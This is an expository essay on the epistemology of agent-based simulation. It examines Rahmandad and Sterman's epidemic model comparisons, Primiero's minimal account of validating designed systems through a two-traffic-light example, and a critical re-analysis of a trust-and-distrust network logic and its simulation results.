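Modellers can also represent agent-based models as Markov chains. A Markov chain lists every state the whole system can be in and, for each one, the probabilities of what comes next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so that state has to include anything the agents remember. *Agent-Based Modelling: An Overview with Application to Disease Dynamics* (Shoukat and Moghadas, 2020) explains that the behaviour of the group then follows by projection, which merges all the detailed states that look the same at the level of the group. Theorems about Markov chains describe their long-run behaviour, but the paper still counts the lack of a well-established theory for rigorous analysis as a drawback of agent-based modelling.

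One obstacle is the number of states. A row of ten agents, five of each type, has 252 possible arrangements, which a computer could go through one by one. Schelling's row of 70 has about 10²⁰, even if we ignore whose turn it is. A model may also take too long to reach its long-run behavior for that behavior to matter. Epstein cites a model of economic classes that he built with two colleagues, in which the time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with both the number of agents and the length of their memories. That time becomes astronomical with more than 100 agents who each remember more than ten steps.

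Projection can make the problem manageable if the agents are interchangeable. In an epidemic among 200 people, each in one of four stages, there are about 10¹²⁰ ways to assign people to stages. If everyone is alike and equally likely to meet everyone else, only the number of people in each stage matters, which leaves fewer than 1.4 million combinations. If people meet only their own contacts, these counts are not enough, because it also matters who is infected. Whether the agents are interchangeable also largely determines whether an averaged equation is accurate.

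### One epidemic, two kinds of model

Disagreements between models can have practical consequences. After the attacks of 2001, several teams simulated a smallpox attack to decide whether to vaccinate everyone or only the contacts of infected people. A team that used differential equations favoured vaccinating everyone, while two teams that used agent-based models favoured targeting contacts. Two members of the first team then put one agent-based team's parameters into their own equations and closely reproduced its results. They concluded that the disagreement came from the parameters, not the type of model.

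In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (2007, published in *Management Science* in 2008), Rahmandad and Sterman recount this dispute and try to avoid the confusion by giving both kinds of model the same parameters. They use a standard epidemic model in which people are susceptible, exposed, infected or removed (recovered or dead). In the equations, new infections are proportional to the susceptible share of the whole population. This is the mean-field step, since it assumes that every infectious person meets susceptible people at the average rate.

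The population was 200, with two people exposed at the start. Early on, each case would infect about 4.1 others. Rahmandad and Sterman ran the agent-based version 1,000 times on each of five contact networks. In one, everyone was linked to everyone else. In the other four, people had ten links on average. The random network had links placed by chance, and the scale-free network had a few very well-connected people. The small-world network had mostly local links and a few long ones, and in the ring, people were linked only to their five nearest neighbours on each side. The table gives the averages for agents who all had the same expected number of contacts.

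| Model | Infected in the end | Day of the peak | Ill at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 98% | 48 | 27% |
| Agents, everyone linked | 97% | 50 | 29% |
| Agents, random | 92% | 53 | 27% |
| Agents, scale-free | 92% | 61 | 25% |
| Agents, small-world | 92% | 87 | 18% |
| Agents, ring | 65% | 84 | 9% |

The two kinds of model agree closely when everyone is alike and can meet everyone, and they differ most on the ring. There, an infected person's neighbours soon catch the disease from one another, leaving few people nearby to infect even if most of the population is still healthy. The mean-field equation overestimates the spread because it assumes that infected people have an average number of susceptible neighbours. The same kind of averaging makes the equation underestimate growth in the Shnerb model, where B agents have more catalysts around them than average.

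Rahmandad and Sterman also gave individuals different contact rates, and the final share infected fell on every network, to 90% with everyone linked and 51% on the ring. The most sociable people caught the disease early and were soon removed, and it then spread less easily among the rest. Varying the population from 50 to 800 people made little difference.

Chance produced another discrepancy. In the equations, an epidemic always takes off if each early case infects more than one other person on average. Among the agents, the first few cases sometimes recovered before passing the disease on. Even when all the agents were alike and linked to one another, the disease infected fewer than 10% of them in 1.8% of runs. Rahmandad and Sterman point out that modellers can capture this effect without agents, by keeping the four groups and moving whole numbers of people between them at random.

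Rahmandad and Sterman argue that the differences in the averages are often too small to matter in practice, because single runs vary so much. On the scale-free network with varied contacts, the epidemic peaked on day 44 on average, compared with day 48 in the equations, but the middle 95% of runs peaked between days 4 and 75. A four-day difference matters little to a health official who has to prepare for that whole range. The argument is weaker for the ring. With identical agents, the equations' figure of 98% infected is within the range of the runs only because that range is so wide, and it is still far above their average of 65%.

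Rahmandad and Sterman then treated single agent-based runs as if they were real outbreaks, and adjusted the parameters of the equations to fit the number of cases over time. The equations fit very well on every network, and typically accounted for more than 98% of the variation even on the ring. But the parameters fitted to the ring implied that each early case infected only about 1.6 others, when the true figure was 4.1. The estimate was low because it included the effect of the network, so anyone who took it for a property of the disease alone would badly underestimate how fast the disease could spread through a crowd that mixed freely.

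## Primiero's minimal account

For the orbit and the catalyst model, programmers had equations to check their programs against. An engineer who is still designing a system may have neither equations nor a system to observe. Primiero argues that the engineer can still learn from a simulation. The engineer states how an ideal version of the system would behave, then uses the runs both to test the program against that ideal and to improve the ideal. The main difficulty is whether the engineer can test the program against an ideal that the runs are also used to revise.

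### A different order of work

Primiero finds the same assumption in every general position on simulation that he reviews, from Frigg and Reiss's to Humphreys's. The assumption is that scientists start with an existing system that needs explaining, abstract a model from it, and then use a computer to explore the model. He thinks this order is misleading for robotics and network science, and makes three claims about how work in those fields differs.

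Primiero claims that in the artificial sciences the designed model sets the "reality of reference", the standard by which engineers judge the rest. In the strongest case, the model is a logic, a set of axioms and rules from which statements can be proved. These statements describe what an ideal implementation would do, so the logic can serve as a formal benchmark. If a run agrees with a provable statement, Primiero takes this to confirm the simulation relative to the model, but the agreement is not evidence that the model is right about the world.

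He also claims that the simulation feeds back into the model, since a designer is free to change the model. An engineer still has to respect some facts, such as the environment the system will work in and the available technology, but often begins with assumptions stronger than those facts require. Running the simulation may lead the engineer to change these extra assumptions. Sometimes the engineer changes the code first and then rewrites the logic to match.

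Primiero also claims that results hold only for a narrow class of systems. Many natural systems share the same physics or biology, so a finding about one may apply to others. But a designed system has constraints that come from its intended use, and few other systems share them.

### Two traffic lights at a crossing

As an invented example, suppose an engineer wants two traffic lights, A and B, to manage a crossing without a central controller. Each light is an agent that can show red or green and detect the other's colour. The engineer writes a logic with a single axiom, that a light is green if and only if the other is red. Two theorems follow: the lights are never both green and never both red.

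In the engineer's first program, both lights act at every tick of a clock. Each reads the colour the other showed at the previous tick and takes the opposite one. If both start red, both turn green at the first tick, because each has read red. At the second tick both turn red again, and they keep changing together. The axiom contains no clock, so it doesn't specify when a light reads or acts, and the program's choice of timing is a bad one.

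The engineer then makes the lights update in turn, A at odd ticks and B at even ones. A turns green at tick 1. B then reads that A is green and stays red, A reads that B is red and stays green, and nothing changes after that. The run is now consistent with both theorems, but the cars on B's road never move.

To fix this, the engineer adds a limit, so that once a light has been green for three of its own turns, it goes red at the next. A is now green from tick 1 until it goes red at tick 7. B turns green at tick 8 and red at tick 14, and A turns green again at tick 15. At each changeover, both lights are red for one tick.

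| Design | Is exactly one light green? | Does traffic move safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Both lights act together | Never | No, both roads get a green light at once |
| The lights take turns | Always, after the first tick | Only on A's road |
| The lights take turns, with a limit on green | Except at each changeover | Yes, on both roads |

When both lights went green, the engineer kept the logic and changed the program. Primiero calls this using the logic as a practical benchmark. When both lights went red at a changeover, the program violated the axiom but did something useful, because a moment of red lets cars clear the crossing. The engineer can then change the logic instead, to require only that at most one light is green. Primiero calls the logic in this role a variable system of hypotheses. When a run conflicts with the logic, the designer has to decide whether the behaviour is desirable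 in order to know whether to change the program or the logic.

Primiero's claim about narrow results fits only part of the example. How long the cars wait depends on this particular limit and timing. But "at most one light is green" is a case of mutual exclusion, a condition that programmers also impose on programs sharing a printer. A proof about it applies wherever its assumptions hold. The claim is therefore more convincing about what engineers learn from running simulations than about what they prove.

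### Three principles from Floridi

Primiero bases his account on three principles from the philosophy of information, Luciano Floridi's approach of analysing any system in terms of meaningful data.

The principle of minimalism, as Floridi presents it in *A Defence of Constructionism*, is to start from a problem that depends on as few other unsolved problems as possible, and to study it with a model that is controllable, implementable and predictable. A model is controllable if people can modify its features purposefully. It is implementable if they can describe a mechanism for it, which may be a thought experiment, a logical construct or a computer simulation. It is predictable if its maker can infer how it will behave, "at least in principle". Floridi had philosophical questions in mind, and Primiero applies the same criteria to engineering.

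The second principle is that every model describes its system at some level of abstraction. In Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, an observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The analyst then adds a condition, called the system's behaviour, that specifies which combinations of values can occur. In the crossing, two lights with two colours each give four combinations, of which the original axiom allows two and the weakened axiom allows three.

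Floridi also uses a traffic light as an example. A driver needs only one observable, a colour that can be red, amber or green. Someone building the light needs a finer level, with wavelength in place of colour. Each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so the wavelength determines the colour but not the reverse. Several levels related in this way form a gradient of abstraction. Neither the driver's level nor the builder's includes time, so someone working at either cannot ask how long the light stays red. Floridi regards this as an advantage of the method, because stating the level makes clear from the start which questions have a meaning and an answer.

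The engineer's logic describes the crossing only by the colours of its lights, so a light that stays green forever doesn't count as a fault. If the engineer adds the number of cars waiting on each road, the same run shows one queue growing without end. An engineer can therefore write correct proofs and still miss a serious fault, because the chosen variables cannot express it.

The third principle, constructionism, concerns what knowledge is. On Floridi's view, people know something when they can build or model it and can fit what they learn into the relations that account for it. He defends the maker's knowledge against Plato, who argued that a weaver who uses a shuttle knows it better than the carpenter who makes it. Floridi thinks Western philosophy has followed Plato too closely. He quotes Hobbes, who held that geometry allows demonstration because we draw its lines and figures ourselves.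 In Primiero's version, we can control a model because we constructed it. Anything an engineer learns from a run is therefore primarily about the model, and only indirectly about reality.

Floridi notes that a philosopher may accept minimalism and levels of abstraction without accepting constructionism. This matters for Primiero because constructionism is the hardest principle to defend.

### The definitions

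Primiero keeps the words "validation" and "verification" but changes their meanings. For him, validation means checking that the model abstracted from the current program approximates the intended system, within some admissible degree of variation. He calls a model valid in the broad sense if its level of abstraction is appropriate and it is correct, meaning that it yields the right values for the relevant variables. A correct model of the crossing, for example, would let the engineer infer which colours the lights can show together.

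Verification changes too. Primiero calls a simulation verified if it is usable, meaning that it works at some minimal level, and fit for purpose, meaning that its levels of abstraction are appropriate to the model. Programmers still have to test the parts of the program separately and together, but they may also add features that the model lacks, such as each light's count of its own green turns in the crossing.

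Validation and verification together are supposed to provide controllability, the ability to steer the simulation in a desired direction by changing its parameters. In Primiero's account, controllability replaces confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a theory about the world.

Primiero calls the design of a model optimal if it maximises the amount of correct data that people can infer from the simulation at the appropriate level of abstraction. The design is efficient, or calibrated, if it minimises the amount of correct data that the simulation needs to be useful at that level. An optimal model of the crossing would let an engineer learn as much as possible about the lights, and an efficient one would need few traffic measurements to be useful.

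Primiero also offers a tentative replacement, for artificial systems, for Humphreys's definition of a core simulation. A system S provides a core simulation of an artificial system R if it meets four conditions:

1. S is a physical computing device, and it implements a valid and correct computational model, B, of R.
2. S is a verified simulation of B, and gives a usable and fit-for-purpose interpretation of R.
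3. S controls B, the intended model of R.
4. S solves problems that people can formulate within B.

R need not exist when S runs. The third condition is puzzling because it says the simulation controls the model, while elsewhere in the paper the designer exercises control by changing parameters. Primiero probably means that the results of the runs guide changes to the model, as when the endless queue on B's road led the engineer to limit the length of a green light.

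The definition depends heavily on the word "appropriate". The second crossing design, in which A stays green forever, could pass if colour is the appropriate level, but it fails if the engineer has to consider waiting cars. Only the purpose of a crossing determines which level is appropriate.

### What the account does without

The account is minimal because Primiero drops several assumptions that other philosophers of simulation make. He does not assume that a target system exists before the model, or that the theory behind the model is true. He requires only that the theory be correct relative to the variables the designer has chosen.

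Korb and Mascaro, whose middle position Primiero discusses, tie validation to an approximate homomorphism, a mapping from one system to another that preserves the relations among the parts. Primiero expects only a local structural match, which may change as the work goes on, because the program may acquire features that the logic lacks. He adds that designers should not generalise their conclusions beyond the limits of the model.

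Finally, Primiero asks for usability instead of reliability. Winsberg had suggested that reliability could replace truth in judging models, and Primiero describes usability as weaker still. A crossing program that fails once in a thousand runs may be usable for comparing designs but is too unreliable to install on a street. The account therefore mostly justifies the next step in a design process, and judging whether the finished system will be safe requires further evidence.

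Primiero also replaces explanation with problem solving as the main aim. This avoids an objection that, he reports, Till Grüne-Yanoff raised in 2009 against simulations of societies. Such a simulation offers at most a candidate explanation, because different rules can produce the same pattern, as they did on Schelling's board. This is often no problem for a designer. An engineer who finds two rules that both keep traffic moving can choose the cheaper one, whereas a historian has to know which rule people really followed. In Primiero's view, a design simulation explains only the model itself, and only once the model has become stable.

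Primiero leaves open whether the account applies to simulations of natural agents, which he says would need strict scrutiny. This restriction is sensible because designers are free to revise the model only if they are free to change the system. An engineer may weaken an axiom about traffic lights because the lights will follow whatever rule the engineer gives them, but an epidemiologist cannot change how people meet to make the model agree with a program.

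### Does the maker know what the model will do?

The paper seems to have attracted little published discussion. De Mol's *Minimal epistemologies for agent-based simulation* (2019) is a short notice, not a critique, on the website of PROGRAMme, a research project that had partly funded Primiero's work. *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling* (Michelini and Šešelja 2026) still describes philosophical reflection on the method's foundations as fragmented. It proposes treating agent-based models of social phenomena as vehicles of argumentation.

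One objection to Primiero, which nobody appears to have made in print, is that building a model does not reveal its consequences. The first crossing program contained a single rule, yet its author could easily have failed to notice that both lights would turn green together. Simon made the general point that people often can't see what their own premises imply. The difficulty is greater with physical machines. Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, observes that even the designers of autonomous robots can hardly predict how the robots will behave, especially among people and unfamiliar objects. Her observation counts against the idea that making something is enough to control it, though she was not criticising Primiero, whose paper appeared four years later.

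The trouble arises partly because "control" has two meanings here. Floridi calls a model controllable if people can change its features purposefully, and anyone who builds a model can do that. Primiero's controllability also includes leading the simulation in a desired direction, which he equates with predictability. The engineer could change the crossing rule at will from the beginning, but could not lead the lights towards a useful result until several runs had shown what each change did. Floridi's phrase "at least in principle" does not resolve this difference, because the maker would have to infer the behaviour by working through the rules step by step, which is the work that people hand over to the computer.

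Primiero remarks that a designer may know more about a simulation than a user does. This is only a partial answer, because a designer who knows every rule can still be surprised by the result. A better answer is that the designer gains control by running the simulation. The engineer learned that taking turns prevents a double green and that a limit prevents an endless queue by changing the program and watching what happened.

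Schiaffonati's idea of explorative experiments describes this kind of learning. She starts from five uses of the word "experiment" that Matti Tedre found in computing. It can mean showing that a technology works at all, trying out some aspect of it, testing it in the field, comparing it with rivals, or running a controlled experiment in the traditional sense. She adds explorative experiments, which test artefacts instead of natural phenomena. They investigate what an artefact can do in its surroundings when no proper theory is available, instead of testing a hypothesis. The experimenter cannot control all the relevant factors from the start, so some of the control comes only after the artefact is in its environment, which Schiaffonati calls a posteriori control.

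One of Schiaffonati's examples is a robot that has to travel from one place to another. Its designers may have programmed it to avoid obstacles with straight sides, and find it very difficult to predict what it will do when it meets a round one. It may choose the wrong action, or choose the right one and then slip on the floor. The designers can still decide which questions to explore, organise the robot's behaviour for the test, measure its performance and explain what went wrong. Schiaffonati regards these as weaker forms of control, so she still calls the procedure an experiment.

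Primiero credits her with the view that experiments in the artificial sciences are exploratory, but the two write about somewhat different activities. Her experimenters put a physical artefact into surroundings they do not fully control, whereas in a simulation the programmer has also made the surroundings. A simulated robot meets a round obstacle only if somebody has put one in, and slips only if somebody has modelled the floor. Exploration by simulation can therefore reveal unforeseen consequences of the assumptions, such as the double green, but not a factor that the designers left out.

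Constructionism therefore supports a more modest claim than Primiero's. Because people construct a model, they can change and examine it more freely than they could a natural system. But they have to find out whether they can also control what it does.

### A benchmark that changes to fit the program

Using one logic as both a benchmark and a revisable hypothesis may be circular, because if the engineer can always revise the axiom to fit the program, no program can fail. The engineer checked the program against the axiom, found that both lights were sometimes red, and then changed the axiom so that the program passed. The engineer could have changed the axiom in the same way to allow two green lights.

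This too seems to be a new objection to Primiero, but Schiaffonati discusses a related problem. In the natural sciences, experimenters are supposed to be independent of what they study, partly to guard against their own prejudices. In computing, the person who tests an artefact usually created it. In Primiero's account, this person may also write the benchmark.

The best reply is that the purpose of the system lies outside both the program and the logic. A crossing has to let traffic through without collisions, which is why the engineer may allow two red lights but not two green ones. Schiaffonati (2022) points out in *Explorative Experiments* that an artefact has a technical function, so people can judge it by how well it fulfils that function. Nobody can judge an electron in this way. For a team of search-and-rescue robots, the function might be to locate every victim in a building within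 a set time. The designers can then compare the number of victims the robots locate with the number actually there, and rewriting the robots' logic would not change either number.

Parts of Primiero's account support this reply. He says that designers must preserve the constraints of the intended application, and that they tune a simulation to solve a given task. But his definition of "fit for purpose" is weaker, because it mentions only levels of abstraction. A simulation with two green lights can have exactly the same levels as its model, so it could meet that definition. To answer the objection, he would need to add that the design must perform its intended function and that designers may not revise the function merely because a program fails to perform it.

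The designer can also check the consequences of revising a logic. When the engineer replaced "exactly one light is green" with "at most one light is green", the logic lost the theorem that the lights are never both red, and so lost the guarantee that one of the roads can always move. Two lights that stay red forever would satisfy the new axiom. The engineer can see this from the logic alone, and may then add another requirement, for instance that no car waits longer than a certain time. A program that prompted the earlier revision may fail this new requirement.

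Designers can reduce the danger further by deciding before the runs which statements they are willing to give up. Sargent's advice to fix the acceptable range of accuracy early serves a similar purpose in ordinary validation. Designers can also run the program under new conditions after each revision, such as heavier traffic or a light that sometimes misreads the other. These steps make it possible for a program to fail, which is enough to answer the charge of circularity, although the logic is still not an independent check in the way that the real planet is for an orbit program.

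### Which data are correct?

The definitions of optimality and efficiency depend on the phrase "correct data", which Primiero does not explain further. If data are correct when they agree with the logic, every surprise counts as incorrect, although surprises make exploration useful. A double red at the changeover would count against the design until the engineer revised the axiom, and in its favour afterwards. If data are correct when they are true of the finished system, nobody can tell how optimal a design is until the system exists, but the account was supposed to work without a prior target.

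The word "amount" is also unclear. A run of 1,000 ticks produces 2,000 readings of the lights' colours. In the design where A stays green, every reading agrees with the original axiom, but the engineer learns nothing new after the first few ticks. If "amount" meant the number of readings, this would be a very good design for a simulation, provided that it ran long enough.

It would help to count answers to questions instead. On Floridi's account, the level of abstraction determines which questions an analyst can ask, so the engineer could list the relevant ones beforehand: whether both lights can be green, how long a car may have to wait, and what happens if one light misreads the other. A design would then be better if it let the engineer answer more of these questions correctly, and more efficient if it did so with less input. The engineer can prove some of the answers in the logic. Others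 will require repeated runs, and a few, such as how often the real sensors misread a colour, will require measuring the hardware. This reading changes the definitions to make them usable, but Primiero's own wording doesn't require it.

### One criterion or two?

Other writers doubt that verification and validation are the right pair of ideas. Anzola (2023), in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, proposes keeping only one of them. He traces the distinction to software engineering in the 1970s, when computer scientists were mainly interested in programs and algorithms. Researchers who used computers to study the world later adopted it almost unchanged. In his view, the distinction gives the misleading impression that checking a program against a model is purely formal.

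He compares two common tests. In corner testing, a modeller runs the program with extreme settings, such as no agents. If the output still shows signs of interaction, the program has a fault, which the modeller can find without thinking much about society. In the other test, the modeller uses settings for which the right output is already known. If the output is wrong, the fault may lie in the program, the ideas behind it or the data. To tell which, the modeller needs some understanding of the phenomenon, even though textbooks classify this test, like corner testing, as verification.

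Anzola also denies that programmers simply translate a conceptual model into code. There are no fixed rules for the translation, and a surprising run may lead researchers to change the conceptual model but not the program. He suggests calling the technical part debugging or instrument calibration, and treating everything else as validation. He points out that researchers in other empirical fields also calibrate their instruments, but seldom treat calibration as a separate source of justification for their claims.

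| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard usage | The program implements the model | The model matches its target closely enough for its purpose |
| Primiero | The simulation is usable and has levels of abstraction that suit the model | The model has an appropriate level of abstraction and yields the right values |
| Anzola | Debugging or calibration replaces it | It covers all questions beyond the purely technical ones |

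Both philosophers hold that researchers revise the simulation and the model in light of each other, but Anzola restricts his argument to social simulation. He notes that representation is not an issue when verifying ordinary computer applications, because their final purpose is functional. Design simulations fall between social simulations and ordinary applications. The finished robot has a function, but the simulated robot also has to represent the real one and its surroundings well enough for the results to be useful.

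The crossing supports Anzola on one point. The engineer's first program broke no rule about timing, because the axiom contained none. The double green arose in the step from the logic to the program, which even a model written in a formal language did not fully determine. It was neither a simple coding mistake nor a false belief about traffic. Primiero's revised definitions also overlap, since both depend on choosing an appropriate level of abstraction. Anzola gives frequent overlap as one of his reasons for abandoning the pair.

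For designed systems, though, it still seems useful to ask both whether the program satisfies the logic and whether the design serves its purpose. The second crossing design satisfied the original logic but failed its purpose, and the third did the reverse. A single verdict would hide this difference, which the engineer needs to know to decide what to change. Anzola could accept both questions and call the first one debugging. But he describes debugging as a basic preliminary that supports no claims of its own, whereas a formal check can support them. A proof that the program never turns both lights green covers every possible run, including those nobody will carry out.

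## Trust and distrust in a designed network

Primiero's main example of a logic used as a formal benchmark comes from his earlier work with Raimondi and other colleagues. In *Trust and distrust in contradictory information transmission* (2017), they studied networks in which two agents start with contradictory messages and pass them on. They wanted to know when a whole network settles on one message, which they call consensus, and how much checking this takes. They wrote a logic for the agents' behaviour, implemented it in NetLogo, a widely used platform for agent-based models, and compared the runs with what they had proved. They had no observations to compare the runs with because they were not modelling an existing network.

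### Agents that check and agents that do not

The logic grew out of a problem in computer security. If trust is a relation between agents, it tends to spread. When Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Alice ends up trusting Carol, whom she may know nothing about. In the same way, a computer that installs software from one source could accept packages from sources that nobody authorised. Primiero's *A Logic of Negative Trust*, a later paper in the same series, avoids this by making trust something an agent does to a message. Alice trusts a message if it is consistent with what she already holds, and she may then pass it on. If it is inconsistent, she can distrust it, which means rejecting it and passing on the opposite.

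The 2017 logic adds ranks and attitudes. Ranks work like access privileges in an organisation. Any agent may read a message from above, but it has to check a message from below before trusting it. A *sceptic* agent also checks messages from above, while a *lazy* agent does not check at all. The program counts the effort spent on checks. The paper calls checking "verifying", but it is unrelated to program verification. The agent only looks for a contradiction between the message and what it already holds, and nothing in the model makes either one true.

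| Situation | What the agent does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent message arrives from below | Checks and trusts it | The message |
| A consistent message reaches a sceptic | Checks and trusts it | The message |
| A message from below contradicts what the agent holds | Refuses to check and distrusts it | The opposite |
| A message reaches a lazy agent | Refuses to check and distrusts it | The opposite |

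The last row is surprising because Primiero and colleagues introduce lazy agents as ones that accept consistent information without checking it, and in one of their examples a lazy agent passes a message straight on. But Bottone, one of the four co-authors, sets out the formal rules in full in the doctoral thesis *Agoric Computation* (2018), and they have a different effect. Under these rules, a lazy agent does not check, an agent that refuses to check distrusts, and an agent that distrusts writes the opposite of what it receives. A lazy agent with no information will therefore turn a "yes" into a "no".

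### One message and three agents

Suppose A, B and C are computers in a company, ranked in that order from highest to lowest. C sends B a message that a software update is safe. B has no information about the update. Because the message comes from a lower-ranked computer, B checks it, finds nothing against it, trusts it and passes it to A. But A already holds that the update is unsafe. It distrusts the message without checking it and writes "unsafe", so B and C now disagree with A.

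A fourth computer, D, has no information and reads both "safe" from B and "unsafe" from A. The logic resolves the conflict in favor of the message that agents trusted more often on its way to D. B trusted "safe" once, while no agent had to trust "unsafe" because A held it from the start. D therefore accepts "safe", although A has the higher rank.

Messages can also change on their way down. Suppose A sends "unsafe" to a lazy B that has no information. B distrusts the message and writes "safe". If C is a sceptic with no information, it checks B's message, finds no contradiction and accepts it. C believes the opposite of what A said, though neither B nor C had any reason to doubt A. If B had been a sceptic, all three would have agreed on "unsafe".

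### What the logic proves about consensus

A message is valid in this logic if every route it takes ends with every agent accepting it. Primiero and colleagues prove that each valid message corresponds to a network in which all the agents hold it. In Lemma 4, the main result they compare with the consensus runs, they show that a message comes closer to full acceptance the more often agents check it, whether because it came from below or because they are sceptics. It stays further away the more often they refuse to check it, whether because it contradicts them or because they are lazy.

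This benchmark is looser than the theorem that two traffic lights are never both green. It gives the direction of an effect but not its size, and it does not define how close to consensus a divided network is. No single run can violate it, so an experimenter would have to test it by comparing sets of runs that differ only in the number of checks or refusals. The lemma also concerns one message at a time, while two messages compete in the simulation.

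### How the program departs from the logic

When the program starts, two agents, called seeds, hold an answer. One is lazy and holds the message, and the other is a sceptic and holds its negation. All the remaining agents have no information.

Primiero and colleagues added random exceptions to make behaviour more realistic than strict rules would. A lazy agent distrusts a message only 80% of the time, and some sceptics do not check. The table shows the three mixes of attitudes, and its third column is the product of the first two.

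| Mix | Sceptics | Sceptics that check | All agents that check out of scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lazy | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Balanced | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Mostly sceptic | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Two settings change from one mix to the next, so the number of sceptics may not be the only cause of a difference in results. Bottone reports that varying the checking rate between 55% and 95% made no substantial difference, but the mostly lazy mix has a checking rate far outside that range.

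Two of the printed rules also conflict when a lazy agent reads a message from below. One requires a check because of the sender's rank, and the other forbids it because the receiver is lazy. The program gives the rank rule priority, so the agent checks. The logic did not specify which rule to apply, so the programmers had to choose, as with the timing of the traffic lights.

They changed the treatment of conflicts more deliberately. In one version of the program, a message's score is one divided by the sender's rank number, plus the share of all agents that are both linked to the receiver and hold the message. If A has rank 1 and B has rank 2, A's "unsafe" scores 1 + 1/4 and B's "safe" scores 1/2 + 1/4, so D now accepts "unsafe", the opposite of the result in the logic.

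Primiero and colleagues describe this score as a refinement of majority voting, but in their scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many links, the number of neighbours on each side matters only when the senders are equally well connected. An agent's rank number in these networks is one divided by its number of links, so dividing one by the rank number gives back the number of links. Suppose a network has 100 agents, and D hears "safe" from one neighbour with 12 links and "unsafe" from three neighbours with three links each. By the formula in Bottone's thesis, "safe" scores 12.01 and "unsafe" scores 3.03.

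In another version, the receiver takes the message with fewer distrusted links and chooses at random if there is a tie. The pseudocode for this version gives a label only to agents that have none. If the program did only this, consensus would be impossible, because the two seeds start with different labels and at least one would have to change its label. The experiments did sometimes end in consensus, so the program that ran must have done more than the pseudocode shows. The code is public and is a better starting point for verifying the program than the published outline.

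### A change of design between experiments

The experiments used four network shapes. In a total network, every agent is linked to every other, and all have the same rank. In a linear network, the agents form a chain in order of rank. In a random network, the links are assigned at random. A scale-free network grows one agent at a time, and new agents tend to link to agents that already have many links.

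The first experiments used networks of eight sizes, from 10 to 300 agents, with 30 runs at each size and a newly drawn network for every run. In these 240 runs, the final distribution of messages never matched that of the previous run. Primiero and colleagues found no systematic pattern in how often the agents reached consensus, and no systematic relation between the final distribution and either the costs or the ranks of the seeds. They concluded that these "memoryless" networks were not a reliable setting for studying consensus and costs.

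They then added a procedure that erases the messages after each run but keeps the ranks and the trusted links, which are the links over which an agent has checked and accepted a message. The next run starts with the same network and its history of trust. All the later results come from networks that keep this history.

In the study's clearest case of a simulation feeding back into a design, the first runs led the designers to study a different kind of network, one whose agents have dealt with each other before. The feedback was only partial by the standard of Primiero's later account, in which a designer may go back and rewrite the axioms. The change to memory affected the program, but the rules of the logic still cannot carry trust from one transmission to the next.

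The reason for the change is also open to question. A result that varies from run to run can still have a stable average, which the designers could have measured by running the memoryless networks many more times. The new procedure also kept the network as well as the trust, so the more regular results may have come from not redrawing the network alone. The designers could have separated the two effects by running the program on a fixed network and erasing the trusted links each time.

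The stated reason for the change, that it made the results easier to average, is a reason to prefer one experiment to another. But unlike the traffic engineer's reason for allowing two red lights, it does not show that the new design serves its users better.

### Consensus with trust and with distrust

Primiero and colleagues ran one version of the program in which agents could only trust and another in which they could also distrust. With trust only, total networks reached consensus most often, and scale-free networks did so more often than linear or random ones. The figures for random networks are less reliable because many runs hit a limit of 1,000 steps before every agent had a message.

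In scale-free networks of 10 to 30 agents, between 13 and 23 runs out of 30 reached consensus, whatever the mix of attitudes. Chance could account for nearly all of this variation. If the true rate were 60% throughout, about 19 counts in 20 would fall between 13 and 23. The mostly sceptic mix did better than the others only in larger networks.

Distrust had a much larger effect. In balanced scale-free networks of 40 agents, 63% of runs reached consensus with trust only. With distrust, 9% did, and the rate was no higher at any other network size. The 63% is consistent with 19 runs out of 30, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 78%. The 9% cannot come from 30 runs, because two runs would be 7% and three would be 10%. It may come from a larger batch, since some of the paper's other averages use 100 runs. The interval would be 3% to 26% for three runs out of 30 and 5% to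 16% for nine out of 100. In either case, the gap between 63% and 9% is too large to be due to sampling error.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, but each run with memory starts with the links left by the previous one. Thirty such runs therefore probably contain less information than 30 independent runs. A rate measured on one network may also differ from the rate on another network of the same size and shape.

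Much of the drop probably comes from the rule for lazy agents. Half the agents in a balanced network are lazy, and a lazy agent usually reverses a message from an agent of equal or higher rank. Such a network would be unlikely to reach agreement often. If lazy agents accepted every message that did not contradict them, as in the informal description, distrust would arise much less often and might do less harm to consensus.

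Another finding depends even more directly on the program. In a post for general readers, Valente and Primiero describe their most important result as a proof that contradictory information itself leads to more distrust. In a network with no lazy agents, only the routine for contradictions can trigger distrust, so the result follows from the code. The runs add an estimate of the effect's size. In networks of 300 agents, contradictions accounted for roughly 10% of distrusted links. The distrust cost was about a seventh of that in a network where nine agents in ten were lazy.

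### What the checking cost

The trust cost of a run is the number of times an agent checked a message, and the distrust cost is the number of times an agent distrusted one. Bottone gives the average of each cost for balanced networks.

| Network | Trusted links | Trust cost | Distrusted links | Distrust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48 | 941 | 35 | 167 |
| Linear | 78 | 434 | 72 | 130 |
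| Scale-free | 102 | 415 | 75 | 135 |
| Total | 971 | 385 | 264 | 103 |

Random networks are the worst on this measure, with about 20 checks for every trusted link, compared with about four in scale-free networks. Total networks have more trusted links than checks, presumably because links accumulate over several runs while checks are counted for each run. The difference between linear and scale-free networks is too small to mean much. According to the paper's text, linear networks need slightly fewer checks per trusted link, but in its table they need slightly more.

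In scale-free networks where agents could trust but not distrust, the mostly sceptic mix had the highest costs. Average costs for all three mixes lay between 9 and 52 in networks of up to 40 agents, and the gap between them widened as the networks grew. Primiero and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer sceptics if they want consensus and lazy agents if they want low costs. The advice about sceptics holds only where agents cannot distrust, because mostly sceptic networks with distrust reached consensus least often.

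The rank of the seeds seemed to matter little. The share of unanimous runs that ended with the higher-ranked seed's message varied from 1 of 7 to 8 of 26, depending on the network. The paper ranks the three mixes on this measure, with the mostly sceptic one first, but the counts are too small to support a ranking. The 95% interval for 1 of 7 is 3% to 51%.

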